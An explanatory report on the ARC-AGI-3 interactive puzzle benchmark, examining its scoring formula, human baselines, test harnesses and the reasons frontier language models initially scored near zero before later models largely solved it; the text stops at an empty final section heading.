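# Why frontier language models failed at ARC-AGI-3's interactive games

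## The games, the test setup and the launch scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that test how well an AI system copes with unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it on 25 March 2026. Players, human or machine, are not told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by playing. In the foundation's own tests, members of the public solved every game. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models then available, all scored below 1%. By November 2026 a frontier model had scored 100%, but what caused the earlier failure is still an open question.

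### From static puzzles to games

The series began in 2019, when Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 alongside an essay in which he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, rather than how well it performs any particular task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles in the same format that require longer chains of reasoning. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

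Language models made little progress on these puzzles until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Models then improved quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best systems had little room to improve on either older set by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out.

The foundation suspects that some of this success came from training on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colour code, but the prompt didn't include the code or mention ARC. This single example shows that the model knew the format, but it can't establish how much that familiarity raised its score.

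The older ARC-AGI sets use static puzzles that show all the evidence at the start, so the solver only has to interpret it. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player must also uncover the evidence through its own moves. If those moves are uninformative, the player won't learn what it needs to know, however well it reasons.

Chollet's team also hid most of the material this time. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, in three sets:

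- The public set holds 25 demonstration games that anyone can play. The designers made them easier on purpose, for people and for AI.
- The semi-private set holds 55 hidden games for testing commercial models. ARC Prize has to send these games to the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks.
- The fully private set holds another 55 hidden games, which the foundation reserves for its prize competition.

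The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practicing on the public games helps little. The foundation keeps public-set results off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves people had made.

Outside researchers can experiment only on the public games, so much of the evidence about why models failed comes from the easier end of the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private one.

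### One turn of play

Each game, which the designers call an "environment", has a four-character code such as ls20. The games also have longer names, but the foundation keeps them private because a name could reveal what the game is about. The designers kept letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games for a similar reason.

Each turn begins with a frame, which shows the game screen at one moment as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as 4,096 colour numbers. If the previous move set something in motion, such as an object sliding across the screen, the player gets a short series of frames showing the movement. Nothing then changes until the player acts, so there is no penalty for taking longer to decide.

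The player sends one action at a time, which can be one of five keys, an undo that takes back the last move, or a click on any of the grid's 4,096 cells, specified by its coordinates. Each game offers only some of these actions. Most of the complexity is meant to be in the game, with very little in the controls. Players know which actions are available but have to find out what they do. Only moves sent to the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without adding to its tally.

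Zeng and colleagues note that the game gives the player no inventory of objects, no rule sheet, no stated goal and no "shaped reward", the running signal of progress that many machine-learning setups provide.

Suppose a player presses a key and a small blue square moves one step to the left. The most obvious explanation is that the square is the player's piece and the key means "left", but the key might move everything blue, or the square might drift left every turn whatever the player does. A couple more presses would show which is right, but not what the square is for. It might have to reach, push or avoid something, and the player can't be sure which until the level ends.

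Every game has at least six levels, and the player advances by meeting each level's win condition. Some games also have hazards or limited lives. The player has three lives in ls20, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tu93 as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. A new player does not know that tu93 has a maze or that some of its coloured shapes are guards.

The first level is a tutorial, meant to teach the basic idea of the game without instructions. The designers accept that random play will sometimes win it, and for the first level of the game ls20 they put the chance at 1 in 355. They tested later levels more strictly, running up to a million random moves to check that none could be won by luck. Those levels get harder by combining what earlier levels introduced, and they can be much longer. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, while level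 1 takes fewer than five. Completing only the first level is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the game, since it may have won by chance.

### Four abilities and a single score

The *ARC-AGI-3* report names four abilities that the games are supposed to test.

Exploration means acting to get information, since the game provides almost none. Modelling means turning observations into a world model, an account of what the objects are and what each action does that is good enough to predict the next frame. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told, which the designers consider a cornerstone of autonomy. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that reaches the goal, and revising the plan when something unexpected happens.

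ARC-AGI-1 and 2 already tested modelling. The other three are largely new to the series, because static puzzles have nothing to explore and always come with the same instructions.

The foundation combines all four abilities into one score based on how many actions a player uses, on the theory that weakness in any of them leads to wasted moves. That may be reasonable for ranking systems, but it is much less useful for diagnosing why they fail, because the abilities depend on one another. A player who explores badly never sees the evidence needed to build a good world model, and even a perfect world model doesn't help a player who is pursuing the wrong goal. A score near zero would be expected whether a model lacked all four abilities or only one. A model with all four could also score near zero if it misread the grid or lost track of what it had learned.

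### How people took the test

The foundation collected its human data at a testing centre in San Francisco, where it ran sessions several times a week. It recorded 486 participants across 414 candidate games. (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an April write-up from ARC Prize, reports 458 participants.) Participants came from the general public and were not selected for skill at puzzles. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants got one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. They got a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

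Ten people tried each game. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently and seeing it for the first time, completed every level. Games that did not qualify went back to their developers for revision.

The rule matters for reading the headline of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026): "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves all or even most of them. In the solve counts ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, all ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. Across all 25, visitors to the testing centre finished 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%, and these are the easier games.

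This weakens the slogan more than the finding, because players who failed usually completed several levels first. Of the fourteen who tried bp35, at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. The models of March 2026 fell far short of that.

### How the models took the test

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that sends the model frames, passes its moves to the game, and controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. Harnesses range from a few lines of code to elaborate systems with planners, databases and several cooperating models.

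ARC Prize used a nearly minimal setup for its official scores. It gave every model the same short prompt, which explained that the model was playing a game and that the aim was to win. The model had to reply with its next action. ARC Prize's software executed the last action named in the reply and carried the reply's full text over to the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes. ARC Prize supplied no tools, so the models could not run code through the harness and had no program for searching their past moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes this as testing without a harness, meaning one built specifically for these games. ARC Prize now calls this setup the Standard harness.

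The test setup was deliberately sparse, because if an engineer who had studied the games wrote the strategy into the harness, the score would partly measure the engineer's work. Some critics complained that the low scores merely reflected a bare prompt and missing software. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder, that ordinary people manage these games without instructions or tools, and that a system with general intelligence should need no special help either. Systems with custom harnesses are listed on a separate community leaderboard, where the scores are self-reported.

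To make the comparison fair, ARC Prize gave people and models the same prompt and the same list of available actions, and told neither that this was an ARC test. It concludes that neither side had an informational advantage, which seems right as far as the instructions go. But the conditions still differed. A person who forms a hunch on one move remembers it on the next, while a model in this setup kept what it had written in its reply but lost any private reasoning it had left out. The models' written notes were also an aid that the human players lacked, since they had no scratch pad. Which of these differences mattered more is an empirical question that can't be settled by Chollet's argument. Even someone who agrees that a general intelligence ought to pass under these conditions may want to know whether a particular model failed for lack of reasoning or for lack of memory.

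### The March scores

ARC Prize published four results on the semi-private set at launch. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.00%. (A revision of the scoring in April made only a marginal difference.)

Frontier models have since largely solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists November 2026 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December, reports that GPT-6.2 reached its score in a setup that preserves a model's private reasoning between moves. According to the same report, the best result in the Standard harness is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

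The March percentages are scores on the official measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), not shares of games won. RHAE compares the number of actions a model used on each level with a human baseline and squares the ratio. On a set of 55 games, completing one game at human efficiency would add about 1.8% to the score. The best model in March earned roughly a fifth of that across all 55 games.

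In the public game cd82, eight of eleven human players completed all six levels. OpenAI's researchers pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level by the end of July.

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The low scores may be a product of the benchmark's scoring formula, which squares inefficiency and could shrink real partial progress to almost nothing. The Decoder suggested at launch that the games strip away the models' biggest advantages. Those are probably their vast knowledge and fluency in language, neither of which helps much with unlabelled coloured shapes. The models may also have lacked the abilities the designers meant to test. They may have explored too poorly to discover how to win, or they may have seen the right evidence but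 failed to turn it into rules that held up on the next level.

Other explanations have less to do with intelligence. A model working from thousands of numbers representing colours may not have recognised the objects. It may have worked out a game correctly and then forgotten what it had learned, which OpenAI blamed for much of the failure. It also could not use code or other tools to record its observations, test a theory against them and search for a plan.

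## How the scoring turns partial progress into a score near zero

A model can win levels in ARC-AGI-3 and still score close to zero. RHAE, the official measure, deducts credit for every action beyond the human baseline and gives little weight to the first levels of a game. The launch models could therefore have made progress that barely raised their scores, though how much depends on the details of the formula.

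### From actions to a score

The scorer starts with a single level and counts every action the model took there, including those it used to find out what the keys do. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that the RESET command, which sends the player back to the start of the current level, also counts as an action.

If the model completes the level, the scorer divides the human baseline by the model's count and squares the result:

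level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 gets 100% for the level, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, however close the model came to finishing it.

A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115%. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives this maximum in its text, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. Two papers on systems that play the games, *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), describe the official scoring code the same way. A player reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The discrepancy affects only players who use fewer actions than the baseline, so it can't explain a score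 near zero.

The scorer then combines the levels into a game score. Each level's weight is its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 5 counts five times as much:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game level 1 is worth 1/15 of the score and level 5 is worth a third. An unfinished level scores zero, but its weight still counts in the total. The game score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finishes only the first four of five levels can't get more than 10/15, or 66.7%, even if it was faster than people on all four. The overall score is the plain average of the game scores.

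ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the median human, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this cutoff makes almost no difference, since a level won after that many actions would earn less than 4% of its value anyway. That is true of the level itself, but a model has to finish each level before it can play the next, so one that runs out of actions on level 1 also loses the chance to do better on level 2.

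### What a few early wins are worth

A model that clears only the first level of a five-level game scores 1/15, or 6.7%, for the game if it uses as many actions as the human baseline. If it needs five times as many, it scores (1/5)² ÷ 15, or 0.27%.

The five-level game is the report's example, although the report sets a minimum of six levels per game. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%. In lf52, a public game with ten levels, it is worth 1.8%.

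A model needs very few wins to score 0.5% overall on the 55 semi-private games. If every game had five levels, winning the first level of four games at human pace would nearly be enough, even with zero on everything else. If every game had six levels, six such wins would be enough. In the six-level case, a model that used twice as many actions as people would need about 23 first-level wins to get the same score. At five times the human count, winning the first level of all 55 games would give only 0.19%.

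The same effect appears in the public games. ARC Prize's human results give the number of levels in each of the 25 games, 183 in total. A model that matched people on the first level of every game, which serves as a tutorial, and then got stuck would score about 3.5%. A model that finished all 183 levels but took five times as many actions as the human baseline on each would score only 4%.

### Why the designers squared the ratio

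The designers wanted to penalise brute force. Under a plain ratio, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, which they thought was too generous to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. They gave the early levels less weight because those levels are easy and players can sometimes win them by luck. They scored each level separately because long levels would outweigh short ones in a single total of actions. The approach draws on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that rewards both reaching the target and taking a short route.

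Critics accept that wasted moves should lower the score but object to how steeply the formula lowers it. In *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the headline comparison between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that would produce the gap they wanted. momom2 argues that squaring the ratio and favouring the hardest levels makes the score informative mainly when a system is already close to human performance. momom2 also complains that the baseline is noisy, since it may be close to the best possible play on some levels and far from it on others.

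The evidence doesn't support the charge of p-hacking, because the designers published the formula and gave sensible reasons for it. But momom2 is right that scores at the low end are a poor guide to what a weak model can do, since a model stuck on the tutorials and one that finishes everything slowly get similar scores. Some researchers now report other figures alongside the score. *Tycho* (2026), for example, gives the number of levels completed, the actions taken on them, and the actions taken on levels that the system never finished.

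OpenAI adds that ARC Prize doesn't tell models how it will score them or show them their score as they play. A model that has only been asked to win has no reason to save moves. This could explain some inefficient wins, but not failures to win.

### The April rescoring

ARC Prize changed the formula on 14 April 2026, three weeks after launch. Until then, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten human players, and no level could score more than 100%. The update raised that cap to 115% and set the baseline at the upper median of the people who completed the level. The third-fastest person sets the baseline whether four or five people finished, because the rule takes the slower of the middle two when the number is even.

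One reason ARC Prize gave was that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the lowest action count, however well the player did afterwards, and the old baseline was tight enough for this to lower the player's score. The other was that someone could beat the baseline comfortably on every level but one and still score below 100%. Under the new cap, a player can make up for a slow level with fast ones. In a five-level game, a player who earns the maximum on the first four levels can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

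The new baseline helps most on early levels. If ten people finish a level, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. If only two finish, the slower one still sets it. Nearly all of the launch models' points must have come from early levels, so they had more to gain than a system struggling with the last level of each game.

The revised launch table looks quite different from the first one:

| Model | Score at launch | Revised score |
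|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 went from third place to first, and GPT-5.4 dropped from second to third. The looser baseline could explain Opus 4.6's gain, since baselines 41% higher on the levels it won would double its score. It can't explain GPT-5.4's loss, because the new rule either raises a level's baseline or leaves it the same, so the score for an existing run can't fall. A new baseline also can't turn a true zero into 0.10%, as Grok 4.20's revised score would require.

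The games or the runs probably changed as well. ARC Prize released new versions of fifteen of the 25 public games in the same update. *Workspace Optimization* compared the human baselines for those fifteen games before and after the update and found that the total rose from 9,215 actions to 10,253, or 11.3%. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new rule and how much from changes to the games.

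The order of the models means very little when scores are this low. Winning the first level of a six-level game at human pace adds 0.087 percentage points to the overall score, so four such wins would more than cover the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Do humans really score 100%?

The launch announcement's figures of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI are on different scales, as The Decoder warned at the time. The AI figure is RHAE, while the human figure follows from ARC Prize's rule for including a game, so it had to be 100%.

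Using ARC Prize's gameplay logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set under the scoring applied to models. momom2 had earlier estimated 40% to 80% by reading values off the graphs in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

The published results for individual games make a figure around 48% plausible. Twelve people tried the six-level game sp80, and only two finished it. Even if all twelve had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been about 35%. Three of the ten people who tried ka59 never got past the first level.

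The 48% describes an average attempt at one game. A typical person's score across the whole set is harder to estimate. *Tycho* points out that the public files don't link a player's attempts across games, so outside researchers can't follow anyone through all 25. The figure also covers only the public set, and the average on the harder hidden games is probably lower.

Ordinary players also fall short of 100% because the baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. On a late level that most players never finished, the "median human" is the median of a small, unusually successful group.

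The slogan therefore roughly doubles the average tester's score. That is a fair complaint about the headline, but correcting it still leaves a large gap between the testers and the models. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the same public games in June, about a tenth of the average tester's score. On the semi-private set, it scored about 1.5%, compared with 0.50% for the best launch model.

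### How many levels the models won

Counting the levels each launch model completed would be the most direct way to separate the formula's effect from the models' own failure, but outsiders can't do this for the hidden games. Stanford AIMS Lab, which keeps a dataset of the benchmark's results, notes that ARC Prize releases per-game results only for the public set and gives a single overall score for each hidden set.

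A model's score and the cut-off together give an upper limit on how many levels it could have completed. A model has to finish a level within five times the human median, so every level it completes earns at least 4% of that level's weight. A score of 0.50% therefore means that the levels Opus 4.6 completed carried at most 12.5% of the total weight. In a six-level game, the first two levels together carry 14.3%. If the hidden games had six levels each, Opus 4.6 could have averaged almost two levels per game, but only by finishing nearly all of them just before the cut-off. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a maximum of about one level per game.

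Those are the most generous readings of the scores, and the available replays suggest the models did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning records from the successors to two of the launch models. These successors scored in the same range on the semi-private set, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the public games cd82 and cn04, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20. On any of these games, completing the first level as slowly as the cut-off allows would have earned more than 0.1%, so a model that scored 0% can't have completed a single level.

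Opus 4.7 did win the first level of two other games, which makes it possible to see what each part of the formula took away:

| Game | Levels won | Share of levels | Share after weighting | Official game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ka59 | 1 of 7 | 14.3% | 3.6% | 2.04% |
| ar25 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2.8% | 0.15% |

In ka59, the model needed 37 actions, and its score implies a human baseline of about 28. Most of the drop in score comes from the low weight of level 1. In ar25, the model took 136 actions against a baseline of about 32, and squaring the ratio of baseline to actions removed almost all of the remaining credit. The formula shrank these wins to almost nothing, but the model also failed to win six of the seven levels in one game and seven of the eight in the other.

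Opus 4.8's results in June showed that playing faster would not have helped much. It cleared the first level of ar25 in 24 actions, fewer than the human baseline, but that level was worth at most 2.8% of the game's score. In dc22 it cleared the first three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth without solving it. Those three levels were worth at most 28.6% of the game's score, and no change to the efficiency rule would have earned it anything for the fourth.

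The launch models would have looked somewhat better under a simple count of completed levels. If the 55 hidden games had six levels each, a model with six quick first-level wins would have completed 1.8% of all levels but scored only 0.5%. A model that reached the same score through 23 first-level wins, each taking twice as many actions as the human count, would have completed 7%. Judging by these examples, the formula probably turned a result of a few percent into a few tenths of a percent, but it doesn't explain why the models won so few levels.

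Later models scored far higher under the same rules. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in the Standard harness, more than a hundred times the best launch score. *Schema* (2026), a paper from September, gives the April version of the scoring formula.

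## Playing without stored knowledge or language

The Decoder doesn't list the advantages it says the benchmark removes, but the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the games as "avoiding language and external knowledge". A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a test on which none of that text helps should hurt a model's performance more than a person's.

### What the designers left out

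The designers limited the games to Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for the basic notions that people have from early life. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that children typically acquire these notions before the age of four and that all humans share them. The games draw on four kinds:

- Objects hold together and persist, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
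- Shapes can be symmetrical or rotated, and they can have holes, an inside and an outside.
- Things follow simple physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- Some objects act with intent and pursue goals.

ARC-AGI-3's designers excluded anything a player would have to learn later in life. They banned letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, even simple ones such as flowers and keys, as well as cultural conventions such as green for "go".

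Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers tested this by taking two games and asking whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game needs a 200-line program but a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games share so much logic that they probably aren't distinct enough.

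This test compares the benchmark's games only with one another, so it can't show that a game is unlike everything a model has read about. Some of the games resemble older ones. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI system that related lf52 to peg solitaire and another that interpreted ft09 through Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Both systems finished their games. The rule about colours didn't remove every hint either. In tu93, a human participant correctly identified a green endpoint as the goal before reaching it.

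The designers kept language out of the games, but the prompt was in English, and the models could reason in words and write themselves notes. The models had no game text to interpret and, most importantly, no statement of the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) presents the benchmark as measuring the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore and adapt.

A later experiment shows how much written rules can matter. For *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) built 70 games that appear as short strings of text and, like ARC-AGI-3's games, hide their rules and goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the March launch models, won 18 of them. It won 69 when the researchers added a short description of the rules and the win condition, with no advice on strategy. ARC-AGI-3's human players got no rules either, though, so the missing instructions explain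 the gap between people and models only if models depend on instructions more than people do.

### Is a model's reasoning tied to what it knows?

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has broad knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The foundation had already made this argument in its review of the 2025 competition, citing AI's gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a major programming contest. It concluded that AI reasoning "is tied to model knowledge", whereas human reasoning is not.

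ARC-AGI-3's games are designed not to meet the first condition. They meet the second only in part, because the player gets no definite sign of success until finishing a level.

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 also avoid language and specialist knowledge, yet models did well on them, which seems to count against this explanation. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey as of February 2026, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The same model scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later. Removing language and specialist knowledge therefore can't be enough to reduce a score to nearly zero.

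The foundation answers that by then the models did have knowledge of the older puzzles, and it describes a simple way to acquire it. A developer asks a model to invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that a hidden test puzzle would probably resemble one the model had already practised. The test would then require much less adaptation than its designers intended.

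The main evidence is Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour code, which makes it very likely that ARC puzzles were in the training data. But ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the developers had included them on purpose, and said it was "not precisely sure how much" such training was helping.

Vahdati and colleagues add that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. They take this as confirmation that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound". This result is only indirect evidence about frontier models, because the competition entries were small models run under tight computing limits.

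ARC-AGI-3 gave developers much less to practise on. If the foundation is right, the launch models faced an unfamiliar ARC test after long training on familiar ones, which would fit the fall from 68.8% to below 1%. But the new benchmark also required players to gather their own evidence, which could have caused the same fall. The drop alone can't show which change was responsible.

The other half of the argument, that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge, is too strong. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a video game to mask the visual information that lets people use what they already know. Some changes raised the time people needed from 2 minutes to over 20. General assumptions mattered most, such as the assumptions that objects are important and that similar-looking things behave alike.

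ARC-AGI-3 is designed to preserve assumptions of this kind. Its games exclude much of the knowledge that language models rely on but keep much of what people rely on. This is reasonable for a benchmark that uses human learning as its standard, but it means that the gap between people and models partly reflects which kinds of prior knowledge the games reward.

### When familiar games misled the models

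The launch models' immediate successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, often brought the wrong knowledge to the games. ARC Prize reviewed their replays and found that they repeatedly explained unfamiliar games as versions of ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Boulder Dash and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In ls20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only when a figure in the corner of the screen, the "key", matches the goal's own figure (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Guessing Without Momentum*). The key can take six shapes, four colours and four orientations, and the player changes it by stepping on special floor tiles. A player who believes the game is Breakout has little reason to step on a tile twice to see how the key changes.

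In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. GPT-5.5 treated it as a game about falling sand, or as Flood-It, in which the player spreads one colour across a board. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that one object mirrored another, which was the right idea. But it then interpreted the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi in turn, and never settled on reflection as the rule.

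ARC Prize says a small visual resemblance grew into "a full gameplay theory", and the model then wasted actions testing things the game didn't allow. Those actions count towards the limit at which ARC Prize stops a run. *Workspace Optimization* describes the problem as a feedback loop, in which each action based on a wrong reading of the game tends to reinforce that reading. This happens when the model's expectations from arcade and video games don't fit. Expectations that do fit are helpful, and may make it possible to win in a few hundred actions.

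This is good evidence that false analogies occurred, but weaker evidence that they caused the failures. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that encouraged it to describe how it was interpreting the game. A model encouraged to describe an unfamiliar game may well compare it to a familiar one, whether or not the comparison guides its moves. ARC Prize also doesn't report how often the analogies appeared or helped.

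### People make analogies too

Human players use the same shortcut. Liu and colleagues asked people to say what they were thinking as they played the public games, and collected 144 completed runs from 64 participants. In 37 of those runs (25.7%), the player compared something in the game to outside knowledge. AI systems made such comparisons in 26 of 119 completed runs (21.8%). These systems used newer models than those at launch, and harnesses that helped them store observations or build models of the game.

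One participant in bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games. After trying it, the participant dropped the idea and took another route. The AI systems could also abandon wrong ideas. Across their completed runs, they accepted 593 false conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 (76%) of them.

Because all of these runs succeeded, we can't use them to tell whether failed runs contain more analogies. But they show that a player can start with a mistaken analogy and still win. The launch models may have struggled less because they made analogies than because they kept them after the evidence contradicted them.

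Stored knowledge may even have given models an advantage in guessing how a game worked. Liu and colleagues also recorded whether players understood a mechanism before it first took effect. People did so in 4.0% of the cases that the researchers could date, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, playing without an elaborate harness, did so in 9.3% to 13.2%. Part of the difference may arise because models tend to write down their theories more explicitly than people say them aloud. Still, the result suggests that some of what these models knew was useful.

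A model could also fail to act on the right concept when it had one. Aioanei and colleagues studied four ls20 runs by a small 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen family. At the start of level 3, the model noticed the new colour-changing tile in all four runs, and in one it called the tile a "color wheel". In three of the four, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player went to the colour tile before the one that turns the key.

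### Putting names and text back

Experiments that add or remove language give a more direct test, although none used the original games under the original conditions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested Pinductor, a system that uses a language model to work out how small simulated environments behave. Pinductor earned less reward when the researchers replaced meaningful names of objects and environments with uninformative labels.

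A second system, POMDP Coder, lost less from the same change and did better without the names in some environments. The paper suggests that removing a suggestive name can also remove a false expectation, though with only ten runs per condition, some of the pattern may be noise. The models still referred to known games without the names, and Pinductor's output mentioned MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds that AI researchers often use, in 48 of 50 runs.

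Battleday and colleagues rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. They kept the rules and goals hidden and copied the original logic as closely as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five games. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were almost identical, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people.

Gemini worked out how to win the text versions without instructions. This suggests that its main obstacle in the original games was something about their presentation, which suited people better than the model. If the main obstacle had been not knowing the rules, Gemini should have struggled with the text versions too.

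But the researchers changed more than the presentation. They couldn't reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly, and their harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves, which ARC Prize's Standard harness did not. Some runs also used a more elaborate harness with tools, and the researchers counted a game as won if any run succeeded. The experiment shows that Gemini could discover rules of roughly this difficulty in text, but not whether its success came from the text format, simpler spatial demands or better memory.

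### Later success without words

GPT-6 Astra did well on the games even though they still contained no language. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize reports a score of 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The model also made up its own shorthand for its notes. In the game s5i5, it wrote part of a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two movable mechanisms.

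Whether this refutes the foundation's claim about knowledge depends on what the newer models had learned in training. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train models on so many interactive tasks that many short games fall between examples the models have practised. In that case, reasoning could still depend on knowledge, and the developers would have extended that knowledge to small, unfamiliar games. But training broad enough to cover ARC-AGI-3's hidden games would have to teach a model a lot about how to work out new games, which is close to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

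Results on DiG-bench suggest that this kind of preparation had limits in August 2026. Prime Agent, a system running Claude Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 but had already done well at commercial games. OpenAI notes that it had beaten Pokémon FireRed, which players have documented in detail online for two decades, and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The second result shows that the model could play a game it couldn't have read about, but not that it could do so without familiar material. Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a game the model had beaten, and its cards have their effects written on them.

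The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with models depending on text and familiar kinds of game, but the conditions also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol played Slay the Spire 2 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which retains the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI used similar memory settings for ARC-AGI-3's public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The settings added no knowledge of games and no on-screen text, so missing knowledge can't explain that difference. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and unfamiliarity with such games could account for some of the remaining gap.

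## Exploring a game and working out its goal without instructions

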